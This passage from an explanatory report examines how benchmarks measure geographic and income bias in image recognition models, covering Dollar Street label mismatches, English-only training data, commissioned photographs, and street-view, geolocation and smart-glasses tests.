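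Even for the largest model, the gap narrowed only slightly, and mostly because accuracy fell for the richest households. Accuracy on homes with more than $1,998 a month went from 66.9% to 66.1%, while accuracy on those with less than $200 went from 33.9% to 34.1%. The income groups in between gained more from the extra data.

GeoDE's smaller disparity also partly reflects the high scores on that test. The largest model trained on one billion pairs was wrong on 8.5% of African pictures and 4.8% of European ones. With 100 billion pairs, it was wrong on 6.4% and 3.7%. The difference between the two error rates shrank, but errors remained about 1.7 times as common on pictures from Africa. For the CLIP model that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, the ratio was 1.5, with far more errors in both regions. A company deciding whether its product works well enough in Nigeria would care about the error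 rate there, which has fallen a great deal.

Wang and colleagues also estimated what would happen with unlimited training. They fitted the curve

error = *α x*<sup>−*c*</sup> + *ε*

where *x* is the amount of training, *α* and *c* describe how quickly the error falls, and *ε* is the error that would remain however long training continued. For guessing the country on Dollar Street, *ε* fell from 61.0% with one billion distinct pairs to 52.5% with 100 billion. For naming the objects, it was 43.9% with one billion, 44.2% with 10 billion and 44.1% with 100 billion. Such extrapolations are uncertain, but these give no sign that a hundred times as much web data lowers the floor. A floor that high is suspicious in itself, though, because the objects are ordinary and the same models name at least 94% of GeoDE's objects correctly.

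### What counts as a right answer on Dollar Street

Dollar Street's photographers documented how people live, and many of its labels name activities or needs instead of objects. To use it as a classification test, researchers match 96 of its labels to ImageNet categories. The list that Richards and colleagues reproduce includes these matches:

| Dollar Street label | ImageNet category that counts as right |
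|---|---|
| Washing clothes | Washing machine |
| Doing dishes | Dishwasher |
| Source of cool | Electric fan |
| Light source in kitchen | Table lamp |
| Medication | Medicine cabinet |
| Home | Manufactured home |

If a family washes its clothes in a basin, a model is marked wrong for answering "washbasin" and right for answering "washing machine". Such cases are probably more common in poor homes, so the matching itself can produce an income disparity. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) adds that the labels are not mutually exclusive. For example, "couch" and "sofa" are separate labels in Dollar Street, and a picture of a bathroom may also show toilet paper.

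The original labels have a similar problem. According to Nwatu and colleagues, Dollar Street's "refrigerator" pictures include clay pots and cooler boxes. One picture labelled "toothpaste", from a household in Malawi with $84 a month, shows the charcoal the family uses to clean their teeth. The team used software to describe each picture and name the object that served the label's purpose, then used a language model to judge whether that object matched the label. On average, 38% of the pictures did not match. This figure is rough because the software must have misdescribed some pictures, perhaps more often when they showed unfamiliar objects.

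Mismatched labels could create a gap in scores between rich and poor homes even if a model recognised objects equally well in both. Suppose it recognises 60% of the objects in every home, but the label doesn't match the object shown in 40% of the pictures from poor homes and 10% of those from rich ones, and the model gets all of these wrong. It would score 36% on poor homes and 54% on rich ones, a gap of 18 points.

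Nwatu and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having CLIP search for pictures matching each of 270 labels, first by name ("dishwasher") and then by purpose ("an object that cleans dishes and utensils"). Describing the purpose reduced the difference between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer Google model of the same type. It also made the search less accurate overall. For example, when the search described something that cleans dishes, CLIP tended to return pictures of dishes and cutlery. Combining the name with the purpose worked better, clearly improving results for poorer homes and slightly worsening them for richer ones.

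Richards and colleagues found a larger effect by retraining part of a model. An ImageNet-trained network scored 23.5% on Dollar Street, with a 17.1-point disparity between regions. They then used other Dollar Street pictures to retrain only its last layer, which converts the network's description of an image into category scores. Accuracy rose to 76.8%, and the disparity fell to 5.5 points. The rest of the network had not changed, so it must already have captured most of the differences between these objects. Much of the original failure was in matching the objects to Dollar Street's labels.

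Some of the gain may come from learning how Dollar Street's photographers worked, but not all of it, because the retrained model also improved on GeoDE, which it had not trained on. On the objects that the two datasets share with ImageNet, its GeoDE score rose from 65.4% to 77.0%. Its regional disparity on GeoDE fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

The income disparity of about 32 points therefore overestimates how much worse these models are at recognising poor people's belongings, though by how much is unclear. The disparity on GeoDE, whose contributors chose objects to fit the label, is about a tenth as large, but GeoDE also leaves out differences that matter, such as dark rooms and stoves that burn charcoal.

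Bad labels also don't fully explain why more web data did so little for the poorest homes. They limit the highest score a model can get, but they would hide real progress only if the model was already close to that limit. In the example above, the limit for poor homes is 60%, whereas the largest WebLI-100B model was right on 34% of the pictures from the poorest homes. To settle the matter, someone would have to count the mismatches separately for each income group and score the models again without them.

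All these models chose from a list of names. Today's multimodal language models can answer in their own words, and a sensible grader would accept "charcoal" for the Malawian picture, so the disparities found for CLIP-type models may not apply to them.

### The effect of English-only data

Developers can also change which web data they use, rather than how much. To find out what developers lose by discarding the non-English web, Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, on three versions of Google's WebLI dataset. The first had only English image-text pairs, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same pairs as the second, with the text machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three models on each version to measure random variation.

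| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |

The ranking problem from the stove example also occurs with real models. A developer who compared the English model with the translated one on ImageNet would choose the English one, which scores about two points higher. But the translated model is better on all three tests with pictures from around the world. So besides overstating how well models work, ImageNet would lead this developer to choose the wrong one.

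The English model was right on 29.9% of the pictures from the poorest homes and 62.4% of those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on the translated worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points. In WebLI-100B, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs produced a smaller change at every model size. For poor households, choosing which web pages to include seems to matter more than adding more pages of the same mixture.

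Some of the improvement came from translating the captions into English. Without translation, the worldwide model's scores on Dollar Street and GeoDE were within the margin of error of the English model's. Pouget and colleagues point out that the tests use English category names, which favours a model trained only on English captions. A model trained on Hindi captions might recognise an Indian stove but connect it less strongly to the English word. The tests would then show only part of the benefit of worldwide pictures unless the captions were translated.

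A test in many languages doesn't necessarily reveal the difference either, because writing captions in new languages doesn't change what the pictures show. Crossmodal-3600 pairs 3,600 pictures with captions in 36 languages. The three kinds of model did about equally well when the team tested them with the English captions or with English translations of the others. The pictures come from Open Images, which is itself scraped from the web, and the team judged that tourists probably took most of the ones from outside the West.

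Developers can train a model on worldwide data and lose little accuracy on ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues trained one model on translated worldwide data for about the first five-sixths of its training, then on English data. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points higher. Training in the reverse order preserved less ImageNet accuracy. A developer could therefore use the worldwide data first and then adjust the model for English users.

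CLIP filtering seems to do similar harm. Wang and colleagues made three datasets of five billion English pairs each, selecting one with CLIP, one with their own classifier and one at random. The CLIP-filtered data gave the best results on tests such as ImageNet, but both filtered datasets did worse than the random one on tests of cultural diversity. All three were in English and equally large, so the loss came from the filtering. In Pouget and colleagues' study, a filter trained on worldwide data removed about 60% of the pairs, and the worldwide model still beat the English one on Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmarks. Restricting the data to English therefore does harm with or without a quality filter.

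### Landmarks and kettles

Meta CLIP 2 is a larger test of the same change. An English filter would have discarded about 60% of the data that Chuang and colleagues had available, and their method kept it. They compared models of the same size:

| Training data | Pairs processed | Dollar Street | GeoDE | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 37.2% | 93.4% | 52.8% |
| Other languages | 17 billion | 35.7% | 91.7% | 68.6% |
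| Worldwide | 13 billion | 37.2% | 94.3% | 65.8% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 37.9% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

Chuang and colleagues write that changing only the mix of data, from 13 billion English pairs to 13 billion worldwide ones, significantly improved performance. Performance clearly improved on landmarks. The Dollar Street score didn't change, and with more than twice as much training it rose by 0.7 points. The GeoDE score rose by 0.9 points and then fell back. These scores are averages across all pictures, so they don't show whether poor households gained at the expense of rich ones.

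*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The team trained the model on a mixture that was 90% English and 10% other languages, and also changed the training method. Compared with a SigLIP model of the same size, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.2% on Dollar Street, and from 36.2% to 44.4% at guessing the region of a GeoDE picture from ten examples per region. When the team broke down the Dollar Street results by income and the GeoDE results by region, they saw "only very minor benefits, or no benefits".

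The Dollar Street scores in these papers are comparable only within each study. Chuang and colleagues report 36.7% for a version of SigLIP 2, far below the 55.2% that its developers report for a smaller version. Differences in test setup probably explain most of this gap. This is another reason not to treat a Dollar Street score as a direct measure of how many household objects a model can recognise. Chuang and colleagues' best model scored 37.9% on its first guess and 64.0% when any of its top five guesses could count as correct, as one would expect if many labels overlap.

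Wider web data has helped much more with landmarks than with household goods, perhaps because people name landmarks in their captions. Including the non-English web adds millions of pictures of kitchens, but few of their captions would name a single burner. If this explanation is right, better captions for the pictures already online might improve recognition of objects in poor households more than another tenfold increase in pictures.

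### Training on commissioned photographs

Developers could also pay people for the pictures that the web lacks. Ramaswamy and colleagues started with a classifier trained on 38,353 ImageNet pictures, then replaced 29,820 of these with GeoDE pictures. At $1.08 each, the new pictures cost about $32,000.

On the GeoDE pictures that the team set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe, narrowing the gap from 7.2 points to 3.3. Much of this gain must come from learning what GeoDE's pictures are like, because Europe also gained 20 points and already had plenty of pictures in ImageNet. Dollar Street is a fairer test, and average accuracy there rose from 60% to 69% on the 13 objects that the team compared. Light fixtures improved from 36% to 63% and cleaning equipment from 19% to 36%, but stoves fell from 89% to 85% and dustbins from 76%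 to 68%.

The $32,000 of commissioned pictures added nine points, while another 90 billion pairs added 1.2 points to the largest WebLI-100B model. This comparison overstates the value of the commissioned pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues improved a weak classifier that had to recognize only a few dozen categories, whereas a model trained on billions of web images has already learned much of what it could learn from GeoDE.

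Commissioned pictures also carry their own bias. When tested on Dollar Street, a classifier needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to match one trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures. When tested on GeoDE, even a classifier trained on all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures could not match one trained on 250 from GeoDE. Photographs from people's homes are therefore not interchangeable, even if none were scraped from the web, so a developer who wants a model to work in particular homes would do best to collect pictures there.

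Developers can get more from the money if they spend it selectively. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added one region's pictures at a time, accuracy rose more in that region than in Europe, and it was still rising when they had added all the pictures. In nearly every region, accuracy improved most for spices, waste containers and cleaning equipment, so a developer with a small budget could start with those.

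## Whether tests tied to real places measure better

A photograph taken on request still shows what its contributor chose to show. Street images tied to map coordinates largely avoid this. Yang and colleagues built V-IRL to test models on such images at a large scale. The software platform connects models to Google's Street View images, maps and listings of shops and other places. The team used it to test whether models could find places in street scenes, identify them in close-up photographs and follow directions through a city.

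### How V-IRL collects and labels its images

The researchers first chose 14 districts in 12 cities on six continents, including Surulere in Lagos, Shinjuku in Tokyo and the area around Oxford Street in London. They wanted variety, but kept the number small to limit the cost of running the models. Software gathered the Street View positions in each district, the places that Google lists there, and close-up photographs of those places. Google sorts places into 96 types, such as cafes, mosques and bowling alleys, and the team used these types as labels, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

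Automatic collection introduces mistakes, so the team added three filters. One removed places too far from any Street View position to be easily visible. Another removed places with no reviews, because they might have closed. The last used CLIP to score the close-up photographs and kept those likely to show a shopfront. The researchers then checked a random sample of more than 10% of each test by hand and found errors in about 7% of the sample.

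In the detection test, a model has to draw a box around each place it finds and name its type. The map gives a place's coordinates but not its position in the image, so software has to connect the two. Suppose a model labels a box "cafe". The software uses the camera's position and direction to project the box outwards into a widening block of space, called a frustum. It then searches the frustum, up to a set distance, for places listed on the map. If it finds several, it takes the nearest, which would probably hide the others from view. The box counts as correct if that place is a cafe, and as a false alarm if the frustum contains no listed place.

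This makes it easy to add another city, but the labels depend on how complete and accurate the map is. If Google doesn't list a cafe, a model gets no credit for finding it, and the program might match a correct box to a bank behind it. A Street View image may also be older than the listing and show the shop that the cafe replaced. Since the error rate is 7%, such mistakes probably explain only a small part of the models' failures.

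### The 2024 results

For the detection test, a simulated robot travelled through 28 areas looking for 20 types of place. The team measured recall, the share of listed places that a model found and labelled correctly. Average recall ranged from 3.4% for Owl-ViT v2 to 23.7% when GLIP drew the boxes and CLIP labelled them. GLIP alone reached 9.0%.

Most of the errors were wrong labels on well-placed boxes. Yang and colleagues blame the datasets used to train detectors, which cover few categories. Owl-ViT, for example, starts from CLIP but loses much of CLIP's range during detector training. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the models fail because they learned from the Internet. CLIP had the broadest web training of any part of the system, and adding it more than doubled GLIP's recall.

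In the recognition test, ten models matched close-up photographs to place types, choosing from all 96 types each time. The best, a large version of CLIP, scored 41.3%, and the smallest CLIP scored 18.2%. The models did better on common types, such as clothing shops and cafes, than on rare ones, such as mosques and bowling alleys. Udandarao and colleagues found a similar link, but they counted examples in the training data, whereas this comparison counts places in the test. Some types would be hard for anyone to tell apart, since a restaurant and a takeaway can look the same from outside. It is hard to judge how low 41.3% is without a human score for comparison.

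Thirteen multimodal language models took a multiple-choice test on similar photographs. GPT-4 wrote four things someone might want to do, such as attend a yoga session or report a crime, and the model being tested had to pick the one that suited the place. To discourage guessing, the team repeated each question with the options reordered and gave credit only if the model was right every time. InternVL-1.5 came first with 77.6%, followed by GPT-4V with 77.1% and Qwen-VL-Max with 74.3%. When each question was asked only once, the order reversed, and Qwen-VL-Max led with 84.9%.

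Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be better at identifying what a place is for than what type of place it is. These scores can't establish that, because the two tests used different models and different numbers of answer options (four and 96).

In the navigation test, a vision model searched eight views at each position for the landmarks named in a set of directions, and GPT-4 used the results to choose the next move. A run succeeded if it ended within 25 metres of the destination. GPT-4 succeeded on all 18 routes when Google's map supplied the landmarks, and on eight (44%) with the best vision model, a large CLIP. A system that only read the text on signs succeeded on five.

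Eighteen routes are too few for a reliable estimate. On the full set, which is about ten times as large, the success rate with the same CLIP model was 22%, compared with 88% when the map supplied the landmarks. The larger test is stronger evidence that vision was the weak point in 2024, but it is weak evidence about current systems because developers have since replaced all of these models.

A smaller demonstration is more relevant to Yang and colleagues' complaint about "object-centric" training images. The simulated robot looked for rubbish bins, either with a fixed view or by turning and zooming the camera towards anything that might be one. Aiming the camera raised the share of correct reports from 10% to 63% in Hong Kong and from 30% to 71% in New York. The detector did better when the bin was large and central in the image. But there were only six bins on the Hong Kong route and five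 on the New York one, and people also find small, distant bins harder to recognise.

### Weak results in four cities

Models did poorly on all three kinds of task in Lagos, Tokyo, Hong Kong and Buenos Aires. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because Lagos's streets look unlike those of richer cities and the other three cities have mostly non-English signs. Language probably matters, since reading signs alone was enough to complete some of the navigation routes. But Milan, where signs are mostly in Italian, wasn't among the weak cities.

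No city contributed more than two districts, so the comparison is between neighbourhoods rather than whole cities. The models would score higher in a district with many cafes and clothing shops than in one with more unusual businesses, even if they recognised each type equally well in both. To separate the effect of the city from the mix of businesses in each district, the team would need to compare the same types of place across cities.

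### Selection bias in Street View and place photographs

Street View removes one important source of bias, because whether a scene appears depends mainly on where Google sends its cameras, not on whether someone found it attractive. But *s*(*x*), a scene's chance of reaching the dataset, still varies, and for many scenes it is zero. V-IRL's street images can't show how well a model recognises stoves, because they don't include people's kitchens.

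Fan, Feng and Biljecki (2025), in *Coverage and bias of street view imagery in mapping the urban environment*, found that Google's street view images showed only 62.4% of the buildings in their study area, even though they covered most of the roads. On average, the images showed 12.4% of a building's facade. Non-residential buildings were over-represented, so a sample of these images would contain too few homes.

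Street view coverage also varies between and within cities. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord, 2025) covers 28 cities and excludes China and North Africa because they had too few images. For each city, it compares the actual distribution of images with the distribution expected if cameras had covered every road equally often. One measure rises when roads are missing, and another rises when images are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods.

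Among more than 50 combinations of city and image provider, Google's coverage of Lagos ranked 10th on the first measure but 49th on the second. Google had apparently photographed most roads, but some areas much more often than others. The second measure may underrate large cities, since Los Angeles, Sydney and Istanbul also did badly on it. In Johannesburg, V-IRL's other African city, the distribution of images matched household income about as well as it matched the road network.

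Repeated visits matter less for V-IRL than for datasets that use every available image of a city, because its software moves from one position to the next within a chosen district. The choice of districts is a bigger concern. The 14 districts were not a random sample, so their results have no margin of error for their cities or for the world.

A more basic problem is that the close-up photographs come from Google's online place listings, where business owners and customers upload pictures. The scores of 41.3% and 77.6% are therefore for images that people chose to post on the Internet, the kind of source Yang and colleagues criticise. Filtering out places without reviews adds another bias, because a busy restaurant is more likely to have reviews than a small roadside stall.

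CLIP filtering narrows the selection further. It is sensibly meant to remove pictures such as a bowl of noodles, which don't show what a restaurant looks like from outside. But if CLIP misses more shopfronts in Lagos than in London, the filter hides part of the difference between the two cities. It may also favour CLIP over other models. Yang and colleagues attribute CLIP's first place in the recognition test to the quality of its training data, but its lead over the next model family was only 0.6 points.

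V-IRL found that the models of 2024 did badly at several tasks in cities, but it didn't test the same models on scraped pictures of the same 96 types. Without that comparison, even perfect images and labels couldn't show how much of the difficulty came from training on Internet images.

### Guessing where a street is

In some newer tests based on street images, the model has to work out where an image was taken. This avoids incomplete listings, because the image's coordinates are the answer. For *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) chose 100 cities, from New York to Siem Reap in Cambodia. They drew 100 random points within two miles of each city's centre and discarded those without usable Street View images, which left 1,200 of the 10,000 points.

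This is much closer to random sampling than V-IRL's choice of districts. But the population is still narrow, and each square mile counts equally, so an empty park has as much weight as a crowded market of the same size. The share of points kept also differed, at 7% in the five most visited cities and 14% in the 35 least visited.

The model chooses its own views by turning, tilting the camera or moving along the road, and must give its final answer within eight actions. Mukherjee and colleagues compared this with giving the model four fixed views and with moving it at random. Six volunteers, none of them experts at location-guessing games, explored the streets through the same interface.

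| | City correct, four fixed views | City correct, random movement | City correct, own choice of views | Median error, own choice of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 39.5% | 35.1% | 50.1% | 5 km |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30.3% | 30.0% | 34.5% | 182 km |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.7% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 402 km |
| Geo-R1 7B | 17.5% | 9.2% | 17.9% | 576 km |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20.8% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 580 km |
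| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.4% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 688 km |
| Volunteers | | | 7.1% | 996 km |

Gemini gained most from choosing its own views. Llama 4 Scout did worse when it chose its own views than when it was given four fixed ones, probably because it mostly turned on the spot and rarely moved along the road. The scores therefore depend partly on how well a model explores. Google owns Street View, so these images may be less new to Gemini than to its competitors.

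With four fixed views, five of the six models had clearly larger average distance errors in developing regions than in developed ones. When the models chose their own views, the difference exceeded the margin of error for only two. The results for naming the country are harder to interpret. The paper defines the gap as developed minus developing but treats negative values as better performance in developed regions, which is contradictory for accuracy because higher values are better.

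*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two other sources of images. For 500 panoramas from a location-guessing game, the model had to choose among four countries, usually neighbours. The other 310 images were frames from YouTube and Bilibili videos that explain how to work out a location, and for these the model usually had to give a precise location. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score of the 13 models, at 56.3%.

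The researchers had used open-weight models to remove easy panoramas, such as those showing a national flag or a distinctive script. This may help explain why most of the open-weight models they tested averaged only 19.6% on the remaining panoramas, below the 25% expected from guessing. V-IRL also filtered its images with a model, keeping those that CLIP rated as clear, so scores on both tests partly reflect the model that did the filtering.

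Models did far better on the YouTube frames, which mostly show Europe and America, than on the Bilibili frames, which mostly show China. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a kilometre on 65.6% of the YouTube frames that required coordinates, but on only 6.4% of the Bilibili frames. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to regional bias in the models. That may be part of it, but the video makers chose these images as puzzles, and those on Bilibili may have chosen harder ones.

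Guessing a location requires some recognition, but it is a poor test of whether a model can recognise what it sees. The volunteers in GeoAgent could presumably name almost everything in view, from buses to palm trees, yet they identified the correct city only 7% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models often correctly mentioned tropical vegetation and motorcycle traffic but then chose the wrong South-East Asian country, which is the opposite of the problem V-IRL's critics describe.

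Qian and colleagues' results also suggest that the two abilities are only loosely related. People verified 861 visual clues in the video frames, such as road markings and types of pole, and the team measured how many of them each model used in its reasoning. For models other than GPT-5, whose reasoning was available only in summary, the correlation between using the clues and answering correctly was between 0.21 and 0.39. A model can recognise most of the clues and still be wrong, or get the answer from a single road sign. A high score shows that a model has learned a lot about places, but the model might still fail to recognise a bus in an unlit tunnel.

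### Cameras on glasses and robot arms

Street View mostly shows the world from the top of a car, while smart glasses record something closer to what a person sees. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Meta, combines about 6,200 images from smart glasses with 1,700 public images from the web. Contractors wore the glasses in daily life and photographed things from a list of famous and obscure items. If they couldn't photograph an item, the team looked for a picture of it online.

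The test includes both kinds of image, which allows a rough comparison. The researchers used a CLIP model to search a reference collection for the thing shown in each picture, and it succeeded less often with images from glasses than with web images. Overall, the search found the right item for 52% of the questions, although the collection contained it for 93%. Cropping the pictures by hand raised the success rate only to 58%, so background clutter explains little of the difficulty.

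However, the web pictures include substitutes for things that the contractors couldn't photograph, and these may be harder or easier to identify. The reference images also came from the open web, so the web pictures may have been more like them than the glasses pictures were. A fair comparison would need both a web picture and a glasses picture of each item.

The contractors deliberately made 15% of the glasses images dark, blurred, cropped, partly blocked or rotated. Wang and colleagues scored systems by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, and commercial systems' scores fell by up to 46% on the poor images. The winning systems in a competition based on the test were weaker overall, but their scores fell much less, so a large drop isn't inevitable. The designers chose the 15% share, so the overall score wouldn't apply to someone who wears the glasses mostly at night and would record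 more dark images.

Wrong answers can also come from failures of search or knowledge rather than recognition, because about 89% of the questions need outside facts, such as a sofa's price on Amazon. The best commercial system, built on GPT-5, answered 62.7% of the single questions correctly and 30.5% incorrectly, but these figures don't separate the three kinds of failure.

*SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,422 images, all from smart glasses, and separated questions by whether they required a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models compared, at 43.0%. The best score on questions that required no search was only 50.1%. This suggests that finding facts online wasn't the only difficulty, although these questions can still depend on knowledge that isn't in the picture. The paper included no web images for comparison.

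A robot camera can hold the view constant while the object changes. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025), a robot arm photographed real and 3D-printed objects from directly above, and software cut each object out of its background. Models then wrote captions, which the researchers compared with people's descriptions. The best model's score on CIDEr, a measure of how closely the wording matches, fell from 1.43 for real objects to 0.60 for printed ones. The drop can't be due to framing or clutter, so the model must have relied on something in the objects' appearance. But 3D-printed objects are uncommon in ordinary kitchens, so the test gives little indication of how well the model would do there.

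### Labelling objects by what they are for

Better images don't help if the list of possible answers leaves out what the images show. V-IRL's multiple-choice test partly avoids this problem by describing what people can do in a place instead of naming its type. Nwatu and colleagues' Culture Affordance Atlas applies a similar idea to household objects, reorganising Dollar Street's pictures into 46 functions and 288 kinds of object. Under "sleeping", for example, a bed and a straw mat are both correct. Each of the 367 object-function pairings has a published source, usually an ethnographic study.

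Ordinary category lists omit many of the Atlas's rarest objects. The Atlas team searched the lists of seven image datasets for the 100 rarest, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet's 1,000 categories included eight of them, GeoDE's 40 included none, and the almost 20,000 in Open Images included 61. Thirty-four were missing from all seven lists, although the search may have missed some listed under other names.

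For stoves, a label such as "provides heat for cooking" would cover ovens, single burners and clay hearths. In the earlier search experiments, such descriptions narrowed the gap between rich and poor homes but made results less accurate overall. They can also hide failures, because a model that recognises a kitchen might give the right function even if it can't tell a hearth from a pile of bricks.

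An object's function isn't always visible, either. The Malawian family uses charcoal as toothpaste, while a Dollar Street picture from Togo shows it as cooking fuel. The correct label therefore depends on how the household uses the object as well as how it looks. Photographers who visit a home can ask about this, but someone labelling a Street View image usually can't.

Language models produced most of the new labels. This is cheap, but the models may repeat the errors the labels are meant to reveal. The team corrected 1,458 object names by hand. Twenty-one people from seven countries checked a sample of the function descriptions and judged that 90% fitted the pictures. They didn't check whether the software had named the objects correctly.

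### Comparing the designs

| Test | Population sampled | Who chooses the view | Source of labels | Main cost | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-IRL street views | Listed places in 14 chosen districts | Google sets the position, software the direction | Google's listings | Map and computing fees | No interiors; unlisted and unreviewed places missing |
| V-IRL close-ups | Photographs of listed places | Whoever posted the picture | Google's listings and GPT-4 | Map and computing fees | Posted pictures, filtered with CLIP |
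| GeoAgent | Random points near the centres of 100 chosen cities | The tested model | Map coordinates | Map and computing fees | Only where Street View exists |
| *Where on Earth?* | Game panoramas and video frames | Camera operators and video makers | Coordinates and the videos' answers | Human checking | Chosen as puzzles, with easy panoramas removed |
| CRAG-MM | Things contractors saw or looked for | Mostly the wearer of the glasses | Databases and annotators | Contractors and annotators | Chosen items and a fixed share of poor images |
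| ObjectNet | Online workers' household objects | Random instructions | The request to the worker | Paid photographers | Unusual poses are far too common |
| GeoDE | 40 kinds of object in six regions | The contributor, within set rules | The request to the contributor | $1.08 per picture | Clear views only |
| Culture Affordance Atlas | Homes in Dollar Street | The visiting photographer | Language models and human checks | Relabelling existing pictures | Uneven coverage; some uses aren't visible |

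GeoAgent has the clearest sampling rule, but its labels don't identify the objects in view. GeoDE and ObjectNet label objects reliably, though their instructions determine how those objects appear. A better test of recognition in streets would draw points at random, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, and pay people to label what is visible there. This would cost more than using Google's listings, but it would include the stalls and shops missing from the map.

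V-IRL has much of the material needed to test its own claim about the Internet. For many places, it has both a street view and a close-up that someone posted. A tester could add scraped pictures of the same types of place, have people check all the labels, and give a model the same list of answers for each set. Suppose the model identified 45% of the scraped pictures, 43% of the posted close-ups and 30% of the street views. It would be wrong on 70% of the street views, but also on 55% of ordinary web pictures, so most of its errors would have nothing to do with the switch from web pictures to street views. Cropping every picture to the shopfront and reducing them all to the same resolution would show how much of the remaining 15 points came from distance and clutter.
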